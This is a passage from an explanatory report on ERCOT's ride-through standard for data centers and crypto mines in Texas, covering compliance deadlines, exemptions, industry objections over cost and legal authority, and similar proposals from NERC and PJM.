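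A customer whose site fails to ride through a disturbance has 90 days to report the cause, another 90 to submit a plan and normally 180 more to carry it out. ERCOT can require the site to disconnect immediately if it poses an imminent risk.

### Who is exempt, and who objects

Sites that were running or had ERCOT's approval to switch on by 14 November 2025 are exempt. So are some projects that had signed agreements, paid for their connections and finished their studies by then. A large enough modification ends the exemption.

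None of the sites in ERCOT's four groups meets the standard's voltage requirements, and many of them are probably exempt. The standard keeps new data centers from adding to the problem, but ERCOT has to manage the older sites through operating limits and repairs.

Developers wanted a later cutoff, and the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, asked first for January 2027 and then for June 2026. In its *NOGRR Comments* (2026), the coalition opposed rapid adoption and asked for a process in which engineers would work through several possible solutions. A later cutoff would have exempted more sites, which is hard to justify because simulations had already shown losses well above the threshold.

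Cost is a stronger objection, especially for miners. Jessi Goostree, who heads the Texas Blockchain Council, said compliance would cost its members $500,000 to $1 million per MW, or $250 million to $500 million for a 500 MW site (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*). That would add about 2% to 3% to the cost of AI equipment at $30 million per MW, but far more to the cost of a typical crypto mine. Goostree thinks ERCOT should have studied whether new transmission lines, generators and market services could solve the problem.

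Industrial customers argued that ERCOT and the PUCT have no legal authority to regulate retail customers, and asked ERCOT to label the requirements as guidance. Floyd Walker of the PUCT's staff compared the standard to rules for home wiring, which affect homeowners without regulating them. Katie Coleman, a lawyer for Texas Industrial Energy Consumers, said the group would plan to sue if similar requirements affected its members. ERCOT intends to propose separate rules for other kinds of large loads.

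Other regulators are moving in the same direction. A draft NERC paper recommends the Texas standard as a baseline for requirements across North America, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*. Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that in November NERC and PJM each submitted proposals on large computing loads to federal regulators.

Cooper (2026) wrote in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* that the first sites built to the Texas standard were about to come online that month. Cooper presented them as proof that firm rules can protect the grid without slowing development, but the sites had not yet been through a real fault on the Texas grid. Cooper's company, ON.energy, also sells backup systems that help data centers comply.
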